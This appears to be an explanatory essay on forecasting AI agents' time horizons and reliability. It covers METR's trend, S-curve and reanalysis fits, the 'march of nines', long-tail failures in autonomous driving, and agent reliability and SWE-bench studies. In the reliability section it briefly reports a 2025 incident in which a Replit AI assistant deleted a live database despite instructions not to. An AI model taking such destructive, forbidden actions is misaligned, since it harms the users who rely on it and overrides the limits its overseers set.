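The two results differ largely because the teams measure error differently. METR fits a line to the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. Ge and colleagues minimise the squared error in minutes. Suppose GPT-2's true horizon is two seconds and a curve puts it at one minute. That is 30 times too high, but the squared error is less than 1. If the curve puts Codex-Max at 200 minutes instead of 173, it is only 16% too high, but the squared error is 729. With logarithms, the error for GPT-2 is by far the larger.

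A curve fitted to time horizons in minutes mostly reflects the last few models and is barely affected by the first several years. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to know about the recent past, but it gives little weight to the long stretch of steady multiplication that made METR's trend look exponential.

Ge and colleagues also report how well each curve fits. The mean squared error, in minutes, is 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, because only the S-curve was fitted to minimise this error.

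### Testing the S-curve on later models

An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On METR's old suite, o3 scored 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 scored 109 in July, so the curve must have been at about 100 minutes at the inflection point on 6 June. Its ceiling is therefore about 200 minutes.

Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes on the same suite. METR published that score in December 2025, two months before the date on the preprint, but Ge and colleagues didn't include it. The score alone doesn't refute the curve, because its 95% interval runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

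METR tested later models on the new suite, which gave o3 a 29% longer horizon and GPT-5 a 55% longer one than the old suite did. Raising the ceiling by 55% to account for this puts it at about 310 minutes. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes, or 431 without the public tasks. Its horizon falls to a little over 300 minutes, close to the raised ceiling, only if METR also applies its very uncertain correction for noisy task lengths. Mythos Preview's horizon is at least 960 minutes, over three times the raised ceiling.

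So growth didn't level off where this S-curve does. Someone could fit another S-curve with a higher ceiling to the newer data, but METR's warning about guessing a curve's ceiling from its left side would apply to that one too.

The paper's other model is more interesting because it explains why growth might look exponential and then stop. It splits a model's horizon into base ability *b*, which comes mainly from the first stage of training, and reasoning ability *r*, which developers began to train explicitly with o1:

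$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1+\gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

Each part follows its own S-curve, and *r* counts as zero for models without reasoning. Suppose improvements in base ability raise the horizon from 1 minute to 30 and then run out. Reasoning is introduced at about that time and multiplies the horizon by another 30, to 900 minutes, before its gains run out too. On a logarithmic chart, the two S-curves can form a nearly straight line, which ends when the second curve levels off. Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any number of evenly spaced S-curves multiplied together.

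In the proof, growth slows as each component levels off, whereas METR's trend has sped up since 2024. The fitted model can account for a speed-up because it includes the reasoning component only from the first reasoning models onward. In that model, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning reaches its own on 6 June 2026.

Later scores are much less useful for testing this model. Its forecast stays close to METR's line until about 3 July 2026, so we can't use earlier results to choose between them. Extending the seven-month trend from GPT-5 and Codex-Max gives a horizon of only six or seven hours by that date, or up to about 11 if we adjust for the new suite. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had already passed both forecasts by then, which shows that both were too low but not whether growth later levelled off. By July, the leading models were also too good for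 METR's suite to measure reliably.

The November update is the best evidence so far from the period when the forecasts diverge. If some capabilities are still growing exponentially, as Newsroom America reports, they haven't reached the plateau. But the tasks have changed again, so the new values aren't directly comparable with those on the old chart.

Even a clear failure might not count against the basic idea, because if growth continued, a supporter could add a third S-curve for whatever breakthrough came after reasoning. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the need for breakthroughs is built into their model, and they leave others to judge whether another is coming. Kurzweil's argument is subject to the same uncertainty about new methods, though he expects the next one to arrive.

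The version accepted as a position paper at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference has a bolder title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still describes the work as showing that exponential forecasts are fragile, rather than as offering a rigorous forecast of its own. The evidence supports that more modest claim much better than it supports the title.

### Four curves that fit equally well

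*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, tests the shape of the curve without relying on minutes in the same way. It uses a statistical method from school exams that estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. Both matter because if two students each answer 60% of their questions correctly, the one with the harder questions is probably better.

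In the reanalysis, the students are AI models and the questions are METR's tasks. A task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of its human time, plus a random amount because some one-hour tasks are much harder than others. Ability then follows one of four curves over time:

- a straight line, which corresponds to an exponential time horizon
- a quadratic curve, which accelerates
- a power law, which can accelerate or slow down
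- a saturating curve, which levels off

All four fit the results about equally well, but their forecasts differ. The table gives the average date each predicts for reaching a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals.

| Ability over time | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
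| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The three curves that keep rising reach a one-month horizon within ten months of each other, but they reach a 125-year horizon more than two and a half years apart. For someone planning for the next two years, choosing among them matters much less than deciding whether the curve will level off.

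A commenter from METR objected that the data go back to 2019 and that the other curves probably wouldn't fit the early years well. When the reanalysis then added the older models, the differences in fit between the four curves shrank further. The older data have a kink shortly before mid-2024, which no single smooth curve fits well. The power law favoured acceleration over slowing down, but the saturating curve fitted just as well, so this is weak evidence against a future plateau.

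The forecasts should be even less certain than the table suggests, because the reanalysis treats METR's human times as exact. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also argues that METR's 80% horizons are far too long, which is a separate question from the shape of the trend.

The result is compatible with Kwa's confidence in the slope. The straight-line model gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1, so the data show that growth has been fast but not how long it will last.

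### Whether growth must eventually speed up

Some forecasters expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially, and Kwa calls one argument for this a good one. An AI system that could do everything people can do would succeed at tasks of any length, so its success rate would never fall to 50% and its horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve is finite at every point, so if such a system arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

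A simple calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose again that a task has many steps and any mistake ruins it. With a 1% chance of a mistake per step, a model succeeds half the time at tasks of 69 steps. At 0.5%, that length rises to 138 steps, and at 0.25%, to 277. If the error rate halves every four months, the horizon doubles every four months. Ge and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Sinha and others similarly argue that shrinking gains in accuracy per step can produce exponential growth in task length.

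If the error rate instead falls by the same amount every month, it reaches zero on a definite date, and the horizon grows without limit as that date approaches. But if the error rate can't fall below 0.1%, the horizon levels off at 693 steps. The same mathematical model can therefore produce faster-than-exponential growth, exponential growth or an S-curve, depending on how the error rate falls. METR finds that even strong AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them. People also fail trivial tasks, perhaps once in 100 or 200 attempts, but they can finish long projects because they notice and fix many of their mistakes. An AI system would need to do the same to get past the limit set by its error rate.

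The argument from an infinite horizon also gives no date. The curve could stay exponential for decades or level off for a while before it became steeper. And forecasts are extremely sensitive to small changes in the doubling time. Going from 16 hours to 125 years of working time takes about 14 doublings. If the first takes four months, the total wait is:

| Each doubling takes | Time to reach 125 years |
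|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 2.6 years |
| the same time | 4.7 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 9.3 years |

Kwa notes that in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the corresponding setting can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. Little data is available for choosing that setting. In METR's original paper, a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a definite date, fitted worse than an exponential. The LessWrong reanalysis also fitted a curve of that type, but the data barely moved the estimate of that date from the initial guess.

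The speed-up since 2024 could be the beginning of faster-than-exponential growth or a change from one exponential rate to another. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimates current growth at about tenfold a year and predicts that it will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Developers could increase reinforcement learning very quickly because it used only a small part of their compute. Once it takes up a large part, it can't grow much faster than total compute.

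By contrast, METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests acceleration, since the company's version of the Epoch index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. If that continued and each doubling of the horizon still took about the same number of index points, the horizon's doubling time would roughly halve. But the evidence depends partly on unreleased models, and thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Even if the rate doubled permanently, growth would still be exponential, and it would become faster than exponential only if the rate kept rising.

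It is also unclear what a horizon of several years would mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. Kwa asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who does the whole job alone. METR has no tasks that involve repeated exchanges with a person, so he thinks the question has no right answer.

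## Why reliability is harder to raise than average performance

A model that completes ten-hour tasks half the time might reach 99% success only on tasks of a few minutes, or even a few seconds. That length depends on how mistakes build up during a task and on how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Researchers disagree about both.

### Success over many steps

In the simplest case, a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p* whatever happened before it, and any mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is then *pⁿ*. Turned around, this gives the length of task that succeeds with probability *q*:

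$$n = \frac{\ln q}{\ln p}$$

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% | Steps at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |

Raising a model's success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a chart of benchmark scores, but it lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long with the same overall success rate. Whatever the rate per step, though, the tasks it completes 99% of the time are only about 1/69 as long as those it completes half the time. A customer who wants 99% success on a task the model now completes half the time has to wait until its mistakes are about 69 times rarer.

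People have drawn opposite lessons from this formula. In a 2023 talk, the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun used similar assumptions to argue that autoregressive LLMs, which write one fragment of text after another, are "doomed". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that small gains per step also compound, so a model can seem to have stopped improving on short tests while the tasks it can finish get much longer.

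In one test, researchers gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so a wrong total means the model failed to carry out simple steps.

Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have fallen to 50% until turn 69, so the model's accuracy must have dropped as it went on. Larger models completed more turns without an error than smaller ones, even when both were nearly perfect on the first step.

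To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. When all the earlier totals were correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong totals the researchers inserted, the more often the models got turn 100 wrong, and making the models bigger didn't fix this. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes. Reasoning models didn't have this problem, even when every earlier total was wrong.

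They also asked models to add up a long list of words in a single reply, and measured the longest list each model got right at least 80% of the time. Large models that answered straight away couldn't manage more than six words. Among the reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula above, Gemini made about one uncorrected mistake in 540 steps and GPT-5 one in 9,800. Their success rates per step differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, but GPT-5's list was 18 times as long.

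Adding numbers is very unlike most work. A real project may have several good next steps, and a worker can go back and fix a mistake, whereas this experiment counted any mistake as a failure. Sinha and colleagues accept that a model could do well on their task and still fail at long projects.

Checking can raise reliability without a better model. If a model gets 99% of steps right and a checker catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the success rate per step rises to 99.9%. This works only if the checker doesn't make the same mistakes as the model. In these experiments, telling models to check their own answers didn't fully eliminate self-conditioning, and majority voting among several attempts helped only slightly.

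### A half-life for AI agents

METR's tasks aren't divided into equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead used the minutes a person would need for each task. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes. Its success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, and its 50% horizon would be its half-life. An agent with a half-life of one working day would have a 50% chance of completing a one-day task, but only a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

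Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, although it has one adjustable number per model instead of two. The simpler curve also fixes the ratio between horizons at different success rates. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it and the 99% horizon 1/69 of it. Each additional nine in the success rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

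People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then imply 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes. Another possible explanation he gives is that the data mix people of different ability. Weaker workers fail early, so stronger ones account for most successes on long tasks, and the group's failure rate appears to fall even if no individual's does.

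### Why the 80% horizon is so short

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came fairly close to Ord's ratio, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 was much further off. METR (2026) put its 50% horizon on the old suite at 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant failure rate would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes. The interval around Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is very wide, but Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern on the new suite, with an 80% horizon of a little over an hour and a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

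These models therefore fail short tasks more often, and complete long ones more often, than a constant failure rate would suggest. One possible reason is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) tested this with a Weibull curve, which statisticians use for the lifetimes of people and machine parts:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

Here *S* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *s* sets the scale, and *κ* sets how the failure rate changes during the task. If *κ* is 1, the rate is constant and the curve matches Ord's. The rate falls as the task goes on if *κ* is below 1, and rises if *κ* is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out. Hamilton found that *κ* was below 1 for every model and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, compared with about 0.37 for people. Better models had lower failure rates throughout the task, but *κ* had hardly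 changed over the years.

These results led Ord to abandon the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where he put *κ* at about 0.6 for most agents. This makes the horizons at high success rates much shorter. For a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant failure rate gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours 13 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 9 minutes. With *κ* at 0.6, the 80% horizon falls to 1 hour 31 minutes and the 99% horizon to 31 seconds.

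But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains why a value below 1 doesn't show that any agent becomes more reliable as it works. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on the hard half of its tasks and 16 hours on the easy half. Its failure rate is constant within each task. Yet over the whole set, its 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22 instead of the 0.32 it would be if all tasks had the same half-life. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

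Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, doing a one-hour task twice without failing is as hard as doing a similar two-hour task once. If the rate falls as a task goes on, the two short runs are harder than the long one, because the agent has to get through the early part, where failure is most likely, twice. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling rate in any model. For the leading models on the new suite, two successes on the same task were typically about as likely as one success on a task only 1.4 times as long.

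Zhao's results are evidence against a falling rate for all five leading models on the old suite, but for none of the ten on the new suite when the analysis includes only tasks that people had timed. Zhao's method also assumes that tasks of different lengths have the same mix of difficulty per minute, which nobody can check from these data. Even a rising rate would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that mistakes pile up within a task or that a task that takes people twice as long might be more than twice as hard for an AI system.

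The simplest reading is that much of the gap comes from differences between tasks. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's calculation that in 83% of cases, an AI system either succeeded at every run of a METR task or failed at every run. If the runs were independent, about 60% of cases would come out this way. A customer who needs the same kind of report every week can therefore find out whether a model handles it and, if it does, rely on the model more than its average performance would justify, but a customer who sends a new kind of task each time can't.

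### How to compute an 80% horizon

The method of analysis also affects the gap. METR fits each model's whole success curve with two numbers, so it doesn't measure the 80% point separately. As a result, METR says, a model can improve on very hard tasks yet end up with a shorter 80% horizon. METR describes the 80% figure as originally "kind of an afterthought".

Odd failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon but lowers the 80% horizon. In its analysis of modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon would nearly double, to more than two hours, if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Fitting other reasonable curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%, while leaving out the public tasks lowered most of these horizons.

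*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues instead that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. The argument depends on the difference between a typical task and a random one. Suppose a model's chances of success on three one-hour tasks are 98%, 80% and 20%. Its chance on the typical task is 80%, but its chance on a task picked at random is only 66%, because the hard task lowers the average more than the easy one raises it. Customers send all three kinds of task, so the average is what matters to them.

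For a model that appears to be Opus 4.5, the reanalysis gives an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes on typical tasks and only five or six minutes on random ones. METR's own figure was 42 minutes by then. People who work with METR agreed that random tasks are the right standard, but replied that METR's method already comes close to it because it fits the results of all tasks of each length together. The reanalysis's author withdrew the claim that METR's figures apply to typical tasks.

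A statistician who works with METR had also built a model that averages over random tasks, and obtained 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He thought the difference might come from tasks whose lengths were estimated rather than timed. If an expert guesses one hour for a task that takes four, and an AI system fails it, the task looks like an unusually hard one-hour task. The reanalysis treats such errors as real differences in difficulty, which lowers the horizon for random tasks.

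So for roughly the same model, careful analysts have estimated 80% horizons ranging from about five minutes to nearly two hours. The difference matters a lot to a company deciding which tasks to give a model today, but less to long-range forecasts. If horizons keep growing exponentially, the 80% horizon would reach one month in February 2029 for typical tasks and October 2030 for random ones, according to the reanalysis.

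Even the rough length of the 99% horizon is unknown. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does, although the two fit the data about equally well. Adding tasks to the benchmark would help only if nearly all of them were sound. If 2% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, even a perfect model will score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon will be zero.

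### The march of nines

Karpathy's rule that each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work avoids this problem because it is based on failures rather than task length. He told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that his team at Tesla went through "maybe three nines or two nines" in about five years.

If each nine takes an amount of work *W*, the failure rate *f* after work *w* is

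$$f = f_0 \times 10^{-w/W}$$

where *f₀* is the failure rate at the start. This is exponential progress, since the failure rate falls by a constant factor for each unit of work. At Tesla it halved every six to nine months, on Karpathy's rough figures. That is close to the long-run pace of METR's trend, in which the horizon doubles about every seven months. Karpathy and the optimists can therefore agree about the curve and disagree about how long each nine takes and how many are necessary.

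How much METR's trend improves reliability depends on the shape of the success curve. With a constant failure rate, doubling an agent's horizon halves its failures on a task of fixed length once failures are rare, so adding a nine takes 3.3 doublings. With *κ* at 0.6, a doubling cuts failures by only a third, and adding a nine takes 5.5 doublings. The table compares the waiting times, assuming that each pace continues.

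| Pace | One more nine | Three more | Five more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon doubles every 4 months, constant failure rate | 1.1 years | 3.3 years | 5.5 years |
| Horizon doubles every 4 months, *κ* = 0.6 | 1.8 years | 5.5 years | 9.2 years |
| Horizon doubles every 7 months, constant failure rate | 1.9 years | 5.8 years | 9.7 years |
| Tesla, three nines in five years | 1.7 years | 5.0 years | 8.3 years |
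| Tesla, two nines in five years | 2.5 years | 7.5 years | 12.5 years |

METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as those at 50% and 80%. If so, requiring high reliability delays a use of AI by a fixed number of years but doesn't rule it out.

How many nines a system needs depends on how much harm a mistake can do. A car that completes 90% of ten-mile trips without a serious mistake makes one about every 100 miles. To match the human rate that Patel gives, one in 400,000 miles, its mistakes must become 4,000 times rarer, which is another 3.6 nines. At Tesla's pace, that takes six to nine years. Karpathy believes that a program written for fun needs very little care, but that some software needs as much as a self-driving car, because one bug can leak the personal data of millions of people.

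Systems that work faster also need to be more reliable. Patel says the average driver makes one mistake in seven years, and points out that a coding agent would get through seven years' worth of work much sooner. If the agent works fifty times as fast as a person and makes no more mistakes for the same amount of work, it makes one about every seven weeks.

Karpathy's rule is based on an engineer's recollection rather than a measurement. He never defined the unit of work, and he wasn't sure whether Tesla had gained two nines or three. A company could also reach the next nine sooner by doing more work each year, with more engineers or with AI systems that do some of the engineering. We also have good reason to expect later nines to take more work than earlier ones.

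### Rare events and the long tail

Engineers often improve a system by deploying it, waiting for it to fail and fixing the cause. Whether this adds nines of reliability at a steady pace depends on how common each cause of failure is.

Consider two driving systems that both fail four times in every 1,000 trips. The first fails in 4,000 different situations, each of which comes up once in a million trips. The second fails in four groups of situations:

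- 10 situations that each come up once in 10,000 trips
- 100 that each come up once in 100,000 trips
- 1,000 that each come up once in a million trips
- 10,000 that each come up once in 10 million trips

Each group causes one failure per 1,000 trips. The table shows how many failures per 1,000 trips remain if the engineers fix every situation perfectly the first time they see it.

| Trips driven | Equally rare situations | Long tail |
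|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.96 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 1 million | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 million | 0.0002 | 0.4 |

When the situations are all equally rare, progress is slow at first, but every 2.3 million trips add another nine, as in Karpathy's rule. When they have a long tail, the first 100,000 trips remove almost half of the failures, but after that each tenfold increase in driving removes only about one more failure per 1,000 trips. Someone who saw only the first 100,000 trips would probably expect the long-tail system to end up more reliable, and would be wrong. The tail in this example also stops after four groups, and nobody knows where a real one stops.

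In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Philip Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that fixing surprises as they turn up may never make a car safe enough. Engineers soon fix the common surprises, but a huge number of rare ones remain. New ones keep turning up at a rate that falls very slowly, so engineers learn less from each additional million miles of driving.

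Henry Liu and Shuo Feng describe a related problem in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Dangerous events are so rare that nearly all the data a car collects contain none. A learning algorithm therefore gets few useful examples, and what it learns can vary greatly from one sample of data to the next. The problem gets worse as the car improves, because there are then fewer dangerous events to learn from.

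Both arguments are strongest for a system that can handle only situations it has already encountered. A person who has never seen a sofa fall off a lorry still knows to brake. Patel suggested to Karpathy that general-purpose models now provide this kind of common sense "for free", so deploying AI in a new field might be more like taking a working self-driving car to another city. In the example above, a system that learned to handle a whole group of situations from a few cases would make the tail much shorter. Karpathy partly agreed, but he thought the models still had many gaps and didn't generalise automatically.

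### Proving that failures are rare

A company may fix enough of the tail and still be unable to prove it. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how far a car would have to drive in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Their calculation is the formula for repeated steps again, with miles as the steps. If deaths happen at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is about e^(−*rn*). To show with confidence *C* that the true rate is no higher than *r*, a fleet must drive without a death for

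$$n = \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{r}$$

miles. Americans died in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in the data Kalra and Paddock used. At 95% confidence, this gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years.

The formula also almost exactly matches METR's estimate of the number of tasks needed for a 99% horizon. To show that a model fails at most 1% of tasks of a certain length, a researcher would need to test it on about 300 tasks and see no failures. Showing that it fails at most 0.1% would take about 3,000 tasks, again with no failures.

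A safe fleet can fail the test by bad luck. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A fleet twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. After one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. A company that updates its software during the test can't be sure that the earlier miles still count.

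Optimists reply that a company can count less serious events, which are much more common. Police-reported injuries were about 70 times as frequent as deaths in the RAND data, so a fleet could show that it matches the human injury rate by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury. Waymo's driverless cars have driven far more than that. But a machine may have a different ratio of injuries to deaths than human drivers. It could avoid almost every minor collision and still, very occasionally, fail to detect a pedestrian while driving at high speed.

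Engineers can use simulation to produce rare events as often as they like, replaying a near miss thousands of times with a faster cyclist, a wet road or a later braking point. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Liu and colleagues removed the uneventful stretches from the training data and taught simulated drivers to create dangerous situations. They reported that this made safety testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. But a simulator can only produce events that its makers allowed for or that follow from the behaviour they programmed, and the rarest events on real roads are mostly ones nobody thought of.

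A large fleet encounters rare events on real roads. If it drives four million miles a week, it passes 275 million miles in 16 months, and an event that occurs once in a million miles happens to it about four times a week. No human driver will ever get that much experience, and every car in the fleet can use what was learned after the next update. In the long-tail example, finding the last group of situations takes tens of millions of trips, which is hopeless for a hundred test cars but feasible for a large taxi service.

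A company can build such a fleet only if it starts carrying passengers before it has statistical proof that its cars are safe enough. It can limit the risk by starting in places with slow traffic and good weather, or by keeping a person at the wheel. Software companies can gather experience much faster, because a popular agent may do millions of tasks a day. A one-in-a-million failure then happens daily, but the company learns from it only if somebody notices. Unlike a crash, a wrong figure in a long report may go unnoticed for months.

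## What benchmark scores leave out

Two agents that score 80% on a benchmark can be very different to work with. One may always fail the same fifth of its tasks, which a company can give to people, while the other fails one time in five on every task, so somebody has to check all its work.

A score depends on what the grader counts as success. A program can check whether repaired software runs, but the software's maintainers may want more than that.

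### Consistency across repeated runs

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The Princeton University team used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated airline. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

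Each agent did every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, made the agent's tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as the format of dates. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. Another model read the records of each run and looked for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount. From all this they calculated twelve metrics in four groups, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

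- Consistency: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same.
- Robustness: how much of its accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, formats change or the wording changes.
- Predictability: whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate (calibration), whether it is more confident on the tasks it gets right (discrimination), and a score that combines the two.
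- Safety: how often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are.

If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². Over five runs, an agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. The preprint used a faulty formula that scored every task with mixed results as zero, so *New Paper*, AI as Normal Technology's summary of the preprint, reported scores between 30% and 75%. The corrected scores, which also cover newer models, range from 55% to 87%.

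Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists each agent's results, averaged over the two benchmarks. The table compares the average scores of the five least accurate agents with those of the five most accurate.

| Measure | Five least accurate | Five most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| Same outcome in repeated runs | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Same kinds of action | 0.83 | 0.83 |
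| Same order of actions | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Similar cost | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy kept when formats change | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy kept when wording changes | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Discrimination | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The more accurate agents were only slightly more consistent. An outcome consistency score of 0.81 could mean, for example, that an agent got the same result in all five runs on 70% of tasks and in four of the five runs on each of the rest. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models can solve a problem in more ways, so their runs vary more.

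Calibration and compliance with rules improved much more. The least accurate agent broke a rule in a third of its tasks and the most accurate in only 1%. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. But a well-calibrated agent's confidence may still not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Discrimination is the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so random confidence would score 0.5. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, so its confidence would hardly help a customer decide which answers to check.

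Overall reliability is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an average can hide a rare disaster, such as the one in 2025, when an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

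How small the gain in reliability looks depends partly on the scale. Between the two groups in the table, the failure rate falls by about two-thirds, from 67% to 23%, while the gap between overall reliability and a perfect score falls by almost half. Reliability lags behind accuracy, but by less than it appears from the raw scores.

The consistency score is also perfect for an agent that always fails. The least accurate agent succeeded at only 17% of tasks but scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, about the same as the best agents, largely because it kept failing the same tasks. As a model improves, it may go from always failing a task to sometimes succeeding and then to always succeeding. Its consistency on that task falls and then returns to its original level, even though the customer now has a model that can do the task every time.

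### Whether more capability would be enough

Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately against the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They accept that a model with 100% accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but reply that today's models are far from 100% on realistic tasks and will probably stay far from it because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

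Their reply is right about today's models but less convincing about the future. A company that uses an agent for a fixed job doesn't need it to pass ever harder tests. If the agent's accuracy on that job gets close to 100%, it will also be consistent. Until then, the company needs to know whether the failures are predictable, which accuracy alone doesn't measure.

The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent program for each, and an AI model judged the rule violations. Where possible, the researchers also set the models to always choose the most likely next piece of text. This removes one source of randomness and may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use.

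The small number of tasks also limits what a score can show. Even an agent that completed all 26 airline tasks could, at 95% confidence, still fail up to 11% of similar ones. Repeating the same 26 tasks provides no information about new ones. For the same reason, the roughly 300 tasks that METR would need in each length band to measure a 99% horizon must be highly diverse. A narrow set could omit the kind of task that a model would fail in actual use.

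### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a code change, called a patch, and automated tests check whether it solves the problem. In a real project, a maintainer also has to accept the patch. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how much difference that requirement makes.

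METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Of these patches, 265 had passed the automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and this time accepted only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this strictness by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

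Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated grader. Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the problem.

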